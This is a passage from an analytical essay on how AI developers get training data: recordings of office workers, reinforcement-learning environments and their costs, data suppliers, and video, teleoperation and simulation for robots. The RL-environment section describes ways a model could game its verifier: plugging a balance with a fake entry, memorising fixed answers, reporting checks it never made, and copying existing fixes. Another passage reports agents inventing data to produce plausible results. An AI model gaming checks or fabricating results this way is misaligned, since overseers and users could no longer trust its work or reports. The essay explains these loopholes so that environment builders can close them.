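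In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that even skilled contractors are unsuitable if they work only occasionally, because they lack sustained context. They instead want full-time specialists who spend months designing interactive software. Their company, Mechanize, sells such software, so they stand to profit if people accept this argument. Still, it's hard to see how anyone could demonstrate managing a large software project in a few paid hours.

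### Recording people at their computers

A recording can capture steps that an expert would forget to write down. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired three freelancers for each of 16 office tasks, such as checking attendance data or designing a company's web page. Software logged every click and key press and took a screenshot each time. Sessions averaged 5,831 actions, most of them tiny. Merging neighbouring key presses and scrolls cut the average to 981.

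Even then, a recorded click means little without its purpose. The team split each recording where the screen changed sharply, for example when the worker moved from a browser to a code editor. A language model then merged neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose and labelled them. For example, adjusting a column, making a header bold and adding borders became one step, formatting the sheet. In an automated check, 93% of the steps in the human recordings matched their labels, and 84% were clearly distinct from neighbouring steps.

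The recordings leave out information that processing can't recover. They might show an accountant opening last year's invoice but not the suspicion that prompted it, and they don't capture phone calls. They also no longer show purely human work, since a quarter of the human activities in the study involved AI tools.

Agents may not need to copy people's clicks. Wang and colleagues found that agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual design, while people mostly worked through menus and windows. A model that can correct 500 rows with a short program gains little from watching someone do it with a mouse. It could gain more from seeing what a person checks and when they ask for help, because the agents in the study sometimes invented data to deliver a plausible result.

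Recording employees during their normal work should be cheap, and Meta tried it in April 2026. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta said in an internal announcement that models were good at coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus. Staff could not opt out, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. They feared that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and that the resulting models would replace them. Two days after the recording began, according to Token Runner's timeline, Meta announced that it would cut a tenth of its workforce, which probably made the programme even less popular.

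Meta later let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer found that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the programme on 22 June (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). It was still suspended in September, and Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

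### Building an office to practise in

An RL environment doesn't require watching anyone. Once programmers have copied an application, it can support hundreds of tasks, according to Barber and Denain.

Suppose a developer wants a model to close a small wholesaler's accounts for March. Closing means checking the ledger against outside evidence and making sure that March includes only March's income and costs. The company here is invented, but a builder would go through roughly these steps:

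1. Programmers make working copies of the accounting software, the email program and the document store, and set the clock to 3 April.
2. An accountant fills them with a ledger, a bank statement, an insurance policy, a list of equipment, February's finished accounts and a few dozen emails.
3. The accountant plants problems:
   - The ledger shows $84,210 in the bank and the statement shows $86,925. A supplier hasn't cashed a cheque for $2,800, and nobody has entered an $85 bank fee, so the correct balance is $84,125.
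   - Someone has charged a full year's insurance, $12,000, to March, although only $1,000 belongs there.
   - A haulier made a delivery in March but hasn't billed for it. One email puts the cost at $3,100, and a later one corrects this to $3,400.
   - The ledger leaves out March's $600 of depreciation on the delivery van.
   - A $640 card payment has no receipt.
4. The accountant writes the prompt, which asks the model to close March, save a bank reconciliation and tell the finance director about anything it can't resolve.
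5. Programmers write the verifier, which inspects the ledger afterwards. The bank fee, insurance, haulage and depreciation entries earn 15 points each. The reconciliation earns 15, as does leaving the $640 alone and reporting it. A language model awards up to 10 for the clarity of the message. Changing February's accounts or sending any money brings the score to zero.

The builder then has to look for ways the model could score well without doing the job. If the verifier checks only that the bank figures agree, the model can force them to agree with a "miscellaneous" entry of $85. Because the model will attempt the same task many times, it may learn the answers instead of the method if the amounts never change. Software that generates new amounts for each attempt would prevent that. The model might also earn points by confidently reporting checks it never made, unless the grader can see a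 log of its actions.

The model could also find existing answers instead of doing the work. On coding tasks, models have looked up later versions of a project, where the programmers had already fixed the bug. The equivalent here would be finding a finished set of March accounts in the document store. Barber and Denain's interviewees named such loopholes as their main worry about quality, and one founder said that closing them takes "many many iterations".

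Next, a second accountant solves the task without seeing the answers, to show that it is possible. The builder also tests a current model on it. Interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because the model learns nothing in RL from a group of attempts that all fail. One interviewee would drop a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time.

The copied software is often the weak point. One researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders let an AI write the site and hardly check it. A model that practises on such a copy learns to work around bugs that the real product doesn't have.

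### What an environment costs

Reed cites Mechanize's figure of one engineer-week per environment, but that is for programming, where the workplace is already software. Building an environment for office work requires more copying. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, or 2 to 20 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. If a copy for accounting tasks costs $300,000 and supports 300 tasks at $1,000 each, the total is $600,000, or $2,000 per task.

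Training on the tasks could cost more than building them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, and five separate uses of every task:

64 × 0.5 × $15 × 5 = $2,400

That comes to $720,000 for 300 tasks. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has a reason to make cheap ones look wasteful, and $15 per million tokens is probably well above what a large developer pays to run its own model. But the argument still holds at lower prices, because a task with a flawed verifier wastes the compute as well as the purchase price.

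Environments also go out of date as models improve. The chief executive of Halluminate, which builds environments for finance, estimates that their complexity has to double every six to eight months for them to remain useful (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). That would be an 8- to 16-fold increase in two years.

Halluminate's August 2026 benchmark suggests how complex they have become. In one of its 88 tasks, based on anonymised private equity deals, the model must mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal keep changing. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% across the benchmark. Models left out required changes, chose the wrong method or relied on instructions that had since been replaced.

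### The size of the trade

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. At $2,000 per RL task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 RL tasks. Wang and colleagues counted 2,131 work tasks in O*NET that people do on computers, so an even split would provide about 235 RL tasks for each, though developers spend the most on coding.

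The best-documented supplier is Mercor, which began as a recruiting service. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor's network has more than 5 million experts and that its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. That figure projects a very good month over a whole year. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report that summarises a financial document described by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from AI model developers, and Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

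Two thirds of $614 million is $409 million. At an average of $100 an hour, that pays for 4.1 million hours, or about 4,000 people working full time for six months. This averages less than one hour for each of the 5 million experts in the network, so most of them must have signed up and done little or no paid work.

Other figures are rougher. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, a competitor, has annual revenue of close to $1 billion. They also counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments in January 2026. Halluminate has nine employees and reports annualised revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, though EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this covers much more than environments.

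These sums can't be added together, because a supplier's revenue is a developer's spending. They also overstate how much distinct data exists, because suppliers often sell one environment to several developers. Suppliers charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights.

Programming has by far the most tasks that a computer can check. SWE-rebench, a public collection, started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source code and kept 21,336 tasks, under 5%. Each needed a test that failed before the change and passed after it. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. For wider professional work, Kourabi and Patel consider OpenAI's GDPval the best example, although it leans towards unusually specific digital tasks. Its full version has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI had to commission these tasks, which were written with experts who average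 14 years of experience, whereas the programming tasks could be extracted from existing records by machine.

### Why companies keep their records to themselves

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that "the clearest picture" of valuable work "lives inside enterprises". The claim is probably right, although Foody now sells services to those enterprises and so has an interest in making it. A real company's files contain the rejected drafts, odd exceptions and arguments with suppliers that a contractor making training data has to invent.

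Competition is one reason companies keep their work records private. If a company's records train a general model, its rivals can use that model too. Forethought observes that the winning sales pitch to businesses today is a promise never to train on their data. AI developers are just as protective of their own data. When Meta took over much of Scale AI, then one of the largest data suppliers, several other developers mostly stopped using it so that Meta couldn't see which data they wanted.

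Business records also contain other people's confidential information, and each intermediary that handles the records adds a risk of a leak. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost Meta's business after a data breach.

Privacy law is another obstacle. Under the European Union's data protection rules, a company that collected personal data for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one without a new legal basis. Employees' consent is a weak basis, because people who depend on an employer can't easily refuse. An archive of invoices may also include the names and bank details of sole traders who never agreed to their use as training data. Removing the names reduces the privacy problem but makes the data less useful, because part of a clerk's job is recognising one supplier under three spellings.

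Forethought thinks that offering companies enough money will overcome much of this resistance. A model trained on one company's data can create far more value across the economy than the company could earn from the data itself. So the developer could pay more than the company's expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares, and still make money. If the company won't sell at any price, the developer could offer it exclusive use of the trained model.

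The amounts involved are small compared with AI budgets. In Forethought's example, 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which gives about 300 years of experience per job. Wang and colleagues found 287 American occupations with substantial computer work. Paying 1,000 people in each of them a bonus of $1,000 a month would cost

287 × 1,000 × 4 × $1,000 ≈ $1.1 billion

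This is about what Anthropic reportedly considered spending on environments in a year. The bonus wouldn't cover what employers would charge, which nobody can estimate.

Forethought acknowledges several objections. Chief executives may want to keep running their own companies or hold out for a larger share, and they may not trust the developer to respect an exclusive deal. Employees may resist training their replacements, as Meta's did even though Meta was both their employer and the developer. Forethought replies that once one company in a competitive industry adopts AI, the others will struggle to refuse it. But the argument is about a future in which AI is much more capable and learns from far less data. Forethought accepts that the gains from a deal are much smaller today, which is why few companies sell.

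Exclusive deals have another drawback for anyone building a generally competent system. Each deal releases data for only one company's use, so a thousand of them could produce a thousand specialised models and no general one. Mercor already offers something similar, building a private benchmark for each business customer and training models against that customer's standards. Foody adds that what Mercor learns from businesses helps it serve AI developers better, and vice versa. That may refer only to methods, but a cautious customer would want to know exactly what Mercor reuses from its work for them.

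The price argument is strongest for common work. Thousands of companies close their books every month in much the same way, so a developer needs only a few willing sellers. A bankrupt company also has no competitive advantage to protect. Kourabi and Patel believe that developers' demand for private code is already leading to purchases of defunct start-ups. The argument is much weaker for work that only two or three companies know how to do, such as making the most advanced chips, because they can all refuse to sell and no one else has the records.

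Developers can also get data without persuading its owner to share it. Google runs Docs, Sheets and Gmail, and could learn from how people use them if its lawyers and managers agreed. Reed suggests that developers may enter industries themselves and run whole businesses, which would make the records theirs. Reed also thinks that organisations with unusual data have more bargaining power than they realise, and cites Ukraine as an example of a data owner using that power.

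### Which office tasks are well supplied

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 public benchmarks to O*NET. It uses a generous rule, counting an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test prompts, and 208 of 923 occupations meet it. They include 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics, 33 of 48 in business and finance, and 21 of 51 in office administration, but only 6 of 22 in sales and 9 of 62 in education. The benchmarks reach 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%.

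Benchmarks are only a rough guide to private training data. Combined with what builders report selling, they suggest the following:

| Kind of office task | Supply | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing and extending software | Good | Tens of thousands of tasks with automatic tests |
| Using websites and common business software | Good, and growing | Builders have copied hundreds of sites and applications |
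| Financial spreadsheets and reports | Fair | Many paid experts and checkable figures, but few records of whole deals |
| Reviewing and drafting contracts | Fair | Expensive experts and rubrics, with no automatic test of good advice |
| Clerical work in a company's own systems | Poor | Private software and unwritten local rules |
| Supervising staff, selling and negotiating | Poor | Depends on how other people react |

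Models will probably improve soonest at common tasks, because a developer can spread the cost over more users. The accounting environment above cost $600,000 to build and $720,000 to train on, or $1.32 million in total. O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation, so an environment for every task in a job would cost around $26 million. That is $26 per worker in a job with a million workers. In a job with 500 workers it is about $53,000 per worker, and the developer would have to spend much of it again whenever the tasks became too easy for the models. At those prices nobody will build environments for most rare office jobs, so models will learn those jobs only if practice on common jobs carries over or if the models can learn on the job from very few examples.

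## Collecting data on physical skills

Office work leaves files behind, but physical work often leaves only a finished result. Arepaired pipe, for example, can't teach a robot much about how to repair pipes. Nearly all the data on physical work therefore comes from recordings that someone made for the purpose, and most of the large collections are little more than a year old.

### What a robot example contains

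Suppose a robot with two arms is learning to fold a shirt. Each arm has six joints and a gripper, so 14 numbers describe the robot's pose. Many times a second, a typical recording stores:

- the images from several cameras, some of them mounted on the robot
- the robot's state, meaning its joint angles and how far each gripper is open
- the action, meaning the angles and openings that the robot moves to next

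A line of text such as "fold the shirt" describes the whole recording. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual training method. The model predicts the next action from the images and the state, and training brings the prediction closer to what the robot did. This is next-token prediction with joint angles in place of words. A simple loss is the average squared error. If the robot moved its elbow to 42° and its wrist to 10°, and the model predicted 44° and 9°, the loss for those two joints is (2² + 1²) ÷ 2 = 2.5.

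At 50 actions a second, an hour of recording has 180,000 steps and about 2.5 million joint values. Developers store these in shared file formats such as LeRobot and MCAP. The data company Lightwheel offers the same recordings in both, and *EgoStandard*, its description of one dataset, warns users not to count the hours twice. Robots that share a format still aren't interchangeable, because the third joint value may be for an elbow on one arm and a shoulder on another, and the cameras may be in different places.

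Ordinary video of someone folding a shirt shows where the hands went, but not which commands would move a robot's arm along the same path. Software can estimate the position of each finger, though it can only infer the position of a finger hidden by the cloth. Force is harder to recover, because a hand holding a mug looks much the same whether its grip is loose or tight. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, lists joint torques, touch and the limits of a robot's motors among the things that video of people lacks. Much of the bodily knowledge that Collins calls somatic depends on these things.

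Recordings of touch are still rare. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) presents 100 hours of recordings of people doing mostly professional work, with video from a worn camera, body and finger movements, and touch readings, all aligned in time. The largest collections without touch are about 10,000 times as long.

Some newer robot models, called world action models, can learn from video that has no robot commands. Earlier vision-language-action models predict only actions, while world action models also predict the next images. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) gives the example of learning to push a part into a slot, where the model has to predict both how the arm will move and what will happen when the part touches the slot. Video of a person doing the job can train the second prediction even if it doesn't show how the robot's joints should move.

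### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known estimate of how far robot data lags behind text. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest reported set of teleoperated robot data was about one year long. Goldberg (2025) concludes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that, at the current rate of collection, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset is 100,000 years away.

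Goldberg takes the conversion from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, and doesn't show the sum. Ordinary assumptions give nearly the same result. A training set of 15 trillion tokens has about 12 trillion words. Someone who read 240 words a minute without ever stopping would need

12 trillion ÷ (240 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 95,000 years

But reading speed is a strange unit for robot data, and other conversions give very different results. The table converts the same 15 trillion tokens into years. The robot rows assume continuous recording of the shirt-folding robot above.

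| What counts as equivalent to the text | Years |
|---|---|
| Reading it for 8 hours a day | 285,000 |
| Listening to it without a break, at 150 words a minute | 152,000 |
| Reading it without a break | 95,000 |
| Recording one robot action per token | 9,500 |
| Recording one joint value per token | 680 |
| Also counting images, from three cameras at 10 images a second and 256 tokens each | 57 |

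The last row is too generous, because an image taken a tenth of a second after another contains almost nothing new, and successive joint angles are nearly redundant too. The reading rows are no better founded. There is no natural way to convert hours of robot data into hours of text, and nobody has shown that a second of moving an arm is equivalent to the four words someone could have read in that time.

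The estimate also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot gets. It might need less, because much of a chatbot's training text covers subjects, such as tax law, that don't help with folding shirts. As the comparison with human learners showed, developers also use far more text than a model needs to reach a given loss. And many robot models start from a network that has already learned to recognise shirts from captioned images, so the robot data mainly has to teach movement. But a thousand hours of folding the same towel contain much less variety than a thousand hours of reading, so an hour of robot data could easily be less useful than an hour of text.

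The assumption of a constant rate of data collection has held up worst. The 100,000 years equal 876 million hours. The chipmaker NVIDIA now has about a million hours of recordings of people, or 114 years. If the largest collection tripled every year, it would reach 100,000 years in a little over six years. Goldberg would object that these recordings don't include robot commands, and by that stricter measure the gap has hardly closed. NVIDIA's latest robot model, GR00T 2, used 23,500 hours of teleoperated robot data, or 2.7 years.

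Goldberg believes that general-purpose robots will come eventually. The Robot Report contrasts his timeline with that of Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who believed that humanoid robots would be capable of surgery, factory work and household service within a few years.

### Letting working robots collect it

Goldberg proposes recording robots that already do paid work. Factories run thousands of robots day and night but save little of the data, and most of it would be of limited use because a welding robot, for example, repeats the same movements. General-purpose robots would produce varied data, but they don't exist yet.

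So Goldberg proposes starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the surroundings mostly stay the same. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, makes machines that sort parcels. Over four years, the machines collected a combined 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million parcels, which is about seven seconds per parcel. A few times an hour, a machine drops a parcel and a person helps. The company has used the data to improve the sorting and to teach a related skill, stacking. Waymo similarly uses data from its taxis, for example to teach them to merge on motorways.

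These companies use learned networks for only part of what a robot does. For example, a standard calculation finds the joint angles that put a gripper at a given point, so the robot doesn't have to learn them from data. Goldberg calls this "good old-fashioned engineering". It can make a robot reliable enough to sell before there is enough data to train a general model, and customers then pay for the data collection.

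Robots could collect a lot of data if they sell well. A fleet of 150,000 working 16 hours a day would record 100,000 years of data in one year. But if they all sorted parcels, the data would cover only parcel sorting. Expanding to other skills this way depends on each new skill being close to one the robots already have. That seems plausible for going from sorting to stacking, but it is harder to see which series of profitable robots would lead from sorting parcels to changing a wound dressing.

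### Teleoperation, hand-held grippers, video and simulation

Most developers are collecting data without waiting for such a fleet. The traditional method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while software records its joints and camera images. The data fits that robot exactly. But Potter notes that every recording requires both a robot and a person, operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful. One robot yields only a few hours of data a day, according to 凤凰网's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026), a promotional article about the data supplier Maxinsights. At three hours a day for 250 days a year, collecting a million hours would take 1,333 robots a year. A developer who switched robots might have to start again.

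A cheaper method is to have a worker pick up and assemble things using a handheld gripper like the robot's, with a camera attached. The worker can feel some of the contact through the handle, and the recording shows how the gripper moved and when it closed. It doesn't show whether a robot's arm could have followed the same path, since a robot bolted to a table can't lean round a shelf the way a person can.

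Egocentric video, recorded by a camera worn by the person doing the task, also removes the need for a gripper. Paxton (2026), in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*, argues for it because it is cheap, captures the variety of real tasks, and records real physics. YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's count, but hardly any video on the internet shows work from the worker's point of view.

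Goldberg thought in 2025 that nobody would accurately recover finger movements from two-dimensional video in the foreseeable future. Suppliers have since partly worked around the problem by designing recordings that make these movements easier to recover. Most of EgoStandard comes with 3D estimates of hand positions, and *Practice Makes Precise*, an NVIDIA article (Docca, 2026), describes an open model for reconstructing hand movements and a tool that turns human video into simulated robot demonstrations. These estimates may not be accurate to a fraction of a millimetre, a margin that Goldberg says can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

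Simulation supplies both images and exact commands. If 4,000 simulated robots practise in parallel at normal speed, they get 96,000 hours of experience in a day. This works well for walking and flying. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on tiny changes in contact, bending and friction that are difficult to measure. A robot can also do well in the simulator by relying on the simulator's errors. As a precaution, researchers often vary the friction, lighting and mass at random during training so that the model can't depend on any one value.

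Simulators have improved since Goldberg wrote. NVIDIA's simulator can now model cables, cloth and a strawberry that deforms in a robot's grip. Docca reports that the company MicroAGI used a simulator to train GR00T 2 to swap network cables with a robot arm, but gives no success rate. Simulated data has been a fairly small part of large training sets. GR00T 1.7, the previous model, was trained on about 8,000 hours of simulated data and 32,000 hours of real robot and human recordings, according to NVIDIA.

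| Source | Main cost | Match to the robot | Amount so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | Exact for that robot, often without touch | 23,500 hours in GR00T 2 |
| Hand-held grippers | A worker and a cheap device | Right gripper, but the arm may not be able to follow | 10,000 hours in GR00T 2 |
| Egocentric video | A worker, a camera and a lot of processing | Different hands, no forces | About a million hours in the largest collections |
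| Simulation | Building the scenes, and computing | Exact commands, doubtful contact | As much as the computers can run |
| Working robots | Developing a robot that customers will buy | Exact, but for a few tasks | 22 years, or 193,000 hours, at Ambi |

### Levine's case against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues against relying on simulation, human video and hand-held grippers, the three middle rows of that table. In the 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine compares them to a spork, which can serve as a spoon or a fork but does neither job well.

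A substitute for robot data, such as recordings of people, teaches the right behaviour only if the behaviour works on the real robot, the substitute can represent it, and the model doesn't treat the substitute as a separate situation with its own rules. The last condition gets harder to meet as models improve. A strong model easily distinguishes images of human hands from images of metal grippers, and can learn a different way of acting for each. Developers could hide the hands, but that removes information the model could have used. They could also restrict the recordings to movements a robot can copy, but then they lose much of the variety that made human data attractive.

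Levine accepts substitutes as a supplement to robot data, much as text and images from the web are used now, but objects to using them as a replacement. Levine has a stake in the question because Physical Intelligence has built its models largely on real robot data, but the argument doesn't depend on that stake.

So far the evidence supports the modest version of the claim better than the strong one. The leading models trained on human recordings all still use some data from real robots. But experiments have found that adding human video helps large models a lot, which would be surprising if better models mostly learned to treat human and robot data separately.

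### Collections up to late 2026

Open X-Embodiment, a dataset that 21 institutions pooled in 2023, has more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Its size is given in recordings rather than hours, but at 10 seconds each, which is typical of its larger parts, they would total about 2,800 hours. Ego4D, an older collection of video of daily life filmed with worn cameras, has 3,670 hours.

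Egocentric video datasets then grew quickly. The start-up Build AI released 10,000 hours in November 2025, 100,000 in December and about a million in April 2026, according to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*. The December release, *Egocentric-100K*, shows about 14,000 factory workers doing manual work, for an average of seven hours each. VentureBeat's *Nvidia releases DreamDojo, a robot world model* describes another 44,000 hours of human video.

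NVIDIA has the best-documented large collection, Human-1M. O'Shei reports that it has a million hours of video with head and hand tracking and language labels, and that NVIDIA has released 100,000 of them. Lightwheel plans for EgoSuite-Open100K to include 90,000 hours of video from a head camera and 10,000 hours, described in its *EgoPro*, that add wrist cameras. Stephens, in *EgoSuite-Open100K*, says 10,000 hours were available at launch, while Paxton wrote in September 2026 that all 100,000 were out. The plan covers more than 15,000 tasks, with an average of under seven hours each.

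Other makers have released shorter but more detailed datasets. *Xperience-10M* adds depth, sound and whole-body motion capture to its video. Its 10 million interactions average 3.6 seconds each. Reka has released more than 10,000 hours of housework filmed in real homes.

| Collection | Hours | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | about 2,800 (estimate) | Robots of 22 kinds |
| *Ego4D* | 3,670 | Daily life |
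| *Xperience-10M* | 10,000 | People, with depth, sound and motion capture |
| RekaDaily-10k | over 10,000 | Housework |
| DreamDojo-HV | 44,000 | People in varied scenes |
| EgoSuite-Open100K | 100,000 (planned) | Over 15,000 tasks |
| *Egocentric-100K* | 100,405 | Factory work |
| Egocentric-1M | about 1 million | First-person video from the same company |
| Human-1M | 1 million (100,000 released) | People, with head and hand tracking |
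| Maxinsights' stock | 1.5 million | First-person video for sale |
| JD.com's plan | 10 million | People at work |

The rows can't be added up, because suppliers sell to several developers at once and a developer's private collection may include the public ones. The table is also a poor guide to how many skills the data covers. A thousand hours on a sewing line may contain only a few distinct tasks, and most of these collections are weighted towards homes, shops and factories. Even JD.com's 10 million hours would be only 1,142 years, about a hundredth of Goldberg's figure.

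### What more human video has bought

*EgoScale* (2026), an NVIDIA project, is the clearest test of whether more video makes better robots. The team trained a model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video, with hand movements serving as the actions. As they increased the amount of video, the model's error at predicting hand movements in new recordings fell along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours:

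*L* = *a* − *b* × ln(*D*)

*L* is the error, *D* is the number of hours, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. The error also strongly predicted how well real robots performed after further training. NVIDIA reports that increasing *D* from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled the average share of a task that the robot completed.

Every 20-fold increase in data lowers *L* by the same amount, about 3*b*. Repeating the improvement from 1,000 to 20,000 hours would take 400,000 hours, and repeating it again would take 8 million. Human-1M has more than enough data for the first repeat, and JD.com plans to collect enough for the second. The line can't continue indefinitely, because the error would eventually become negative, and nobody knows where it will start to flatten.

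EgoScale still needed robot data. After training on human video, the model went through a middle stage that used data from people and robots doing similar tasks in similar scenes. This stage used 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, according to Labellerr's *How NVIDIA EgoScale Trains Robots Using Human Hand Movements*. Those 4 hours are tiny compared with the 20,854 hours of human video, but they teach the model how the robot's hand moves.

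Generalist, an American robotics start-up, found a similar trend with its own data. It trained GEN-0, announced in November 2025, on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Prediction error fell as a power law in the amount of data. Models with about a billion parameters stopped learning from new data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. The next model, GEN-1, was trained on over half a million hours, mostly from devices that people wear or hold. Generalist reported that GEN-1 averaged 99% success on a set of simple tasks, up from 64% for earlier models, with about an hour of robot data per task.

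GR00T 2, which NVIDIA presented in November 2026, used the following data, according to 易:

| Data | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric video of people | 403,000 | 92% |
| Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 5% |
| Hand-held grippers | 10,000 | 2% |

In a controlled comparison, adding more human video raised average progress on 72 tasks with real robots from 50% to 70%. Progress gives credit for partly completed tasks, so it is a more lenient measure than success. The result is good evidence that human video helps even when a developer already has thousands of hours of robot data, but not that the robot data was unnecessary.

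GR00T 2 used much less data for each new task. On 50 tasks that the robot had never performed, GR00T 2 succeeded in 71% of attempts after one demonstration and 95% after five. The five demonstrations took under three minutes in total, and the extra training took about half an hour on one graphics card.

For a robot given no demonstrations, 易 reports an average success rate of 40%, while Docca says that it completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. Both could be right, because these are different measures. With three attempts per task and a 40% chance of success each time, a robot would succeed at least once on 78% of tasks, or about 39 of 50.

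Robots have learned some tasks without any robot demonstrations of them. One robot, using only human demonstrations of the task, lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted it on 65% of attempts. Another used recordings from hand-held grippers to learn to assemble a toy truck, and succeeded on 60% of attempts. Both models still needed general movement data from the robots they controlled.

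Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes an open model pretrained only on 50,000 hours of human video, then trained further on robot data. In the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, the model succeeded 92% of the time in tidy scenes like those it had trained on, but 69% when the scenes varied at random.

### What an hour costs and who records it

According to one Chinese estimate, filming an hour of egocentric video costs 100 yuan and processing it costs 500 to 700. Processing includes tracking the hands, marking where each action begins and ends, describing the action and blurring faces. At 7 yuan to the dollar, the total is $86 to $114 an hour, of which filming is an eighth to a sixth. Better hand-tracking software should therefore reduce the total more than cheaper cameras or lower wages would.

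At those rates, a million hours costs $86 to $114 million, and JD.com's 10 million hours would cost around $1 billion. Matching Goldberg's 876 million hours with human video would cost $75 to $100 billion and require about 440,000 people to record full time for a year. That is conceivable, but Levine and Goldberg consider this kind of data second best.

Most of the people who record this footage are factory workers and freelancers. According to Labellerr, Build AI's factories are in Southeast Asia. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, pays gig workers to film themselves, and that its customers include three leading AI developers. Reka's recordings come from a network of more than 100,000 people who wear phones on their heads. They have to pass a test before they start, and they are paid only for the hours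 that the buyer accepts, so any rejected hours are unpaid.

Filming can reveal private things about a home or workplace, and about people who never agreed to be filmed. Lightwheel says that all participants gave informed consent, and that it blurs faces and number plates with software and has people check the results. Consent means less in a factory where the manager has agreed to the cameras, for the same reason that it meant less at Meta. Workers get paid once for each hour of footage, but a supplier can sell it many times, possibly to a company building a robot to do their job.

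### What the best robots can do so far

By late 2026, robots can learn many short tasks with their hands from a few examples. GR00T 2's 50 tasks were brief, since five demonstrations took under three minutes, an average of under 36 seconds each. Errors accumulate in longer jobs, as they do in long office tasks. A robot that got each step right 95% of the time and couldn't recover from mistakes would finish about 36% of 20-step meals like the one in Maxinsights' article.

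Recovering from mistakes makes a large difference. NVIDIA had robots try to assemble three kinds of toy 100 times each. GR00T 2 alone succeeded 71 to 84 times, depending on the toy. With a separate reasoning model to plan the work, check the results and deal with dropped parts, it succeeded 97 or 98 times.

General-purpose models have also started to control robots directly. According to 易, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulated test of 42 two-armed tasks, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. Anthropic also showed it using a real robot to handle a Rubik's cube and unscrew bottle caps, but gave no success rates. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another simulated test, but took 18.56 seconds on average to decide on each action. That is fast enough to plan where to put a glass but too slow to catch one that is slipping. A small version of GR00T 2 takes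 0.124 seconds, and a faster controller carries out the movement.

Reliability over a whole working day is less certain. 易 says that neither GR00T 2 nor Fable 5.2 has shown it can run stably for long periods in complex factories, and that precise work, touch and control of contact forces still take a lot of engineering. Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to making servers, and the company Nexuni is testing it on laundry. Such robots will probably have to match the reliability of Ambi's specialised machines, which take seven seconds a parcel, or about 500 an hour, and drop a few of them. At that speed, a robot that failed 5% of the time would drop about 25 an hour.

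## Testing whether learning carries over to other skills

Developers can't afford to collect data for every skill on a list as long as O*NET's, so they need training on one skill to improve a model's performance on others. The toy formula in the first section treated this transfer as a single known fraction, but it is hard to measure. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model does a task well because it was trained on related tasks or because its developer trained it on that task.

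### Ways to test for transfer

The most direct method is to leave a whole family of tasks out of training, then test the model on it. Leaving out single tasks isn't enough. A model that has practised on 900 invoice puzzles will probably solve another 100, but that is little evidence that it can plan a delivery route. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically checked reasoning tasks, therefore kept everything from the test fields out of reinforcement learning.

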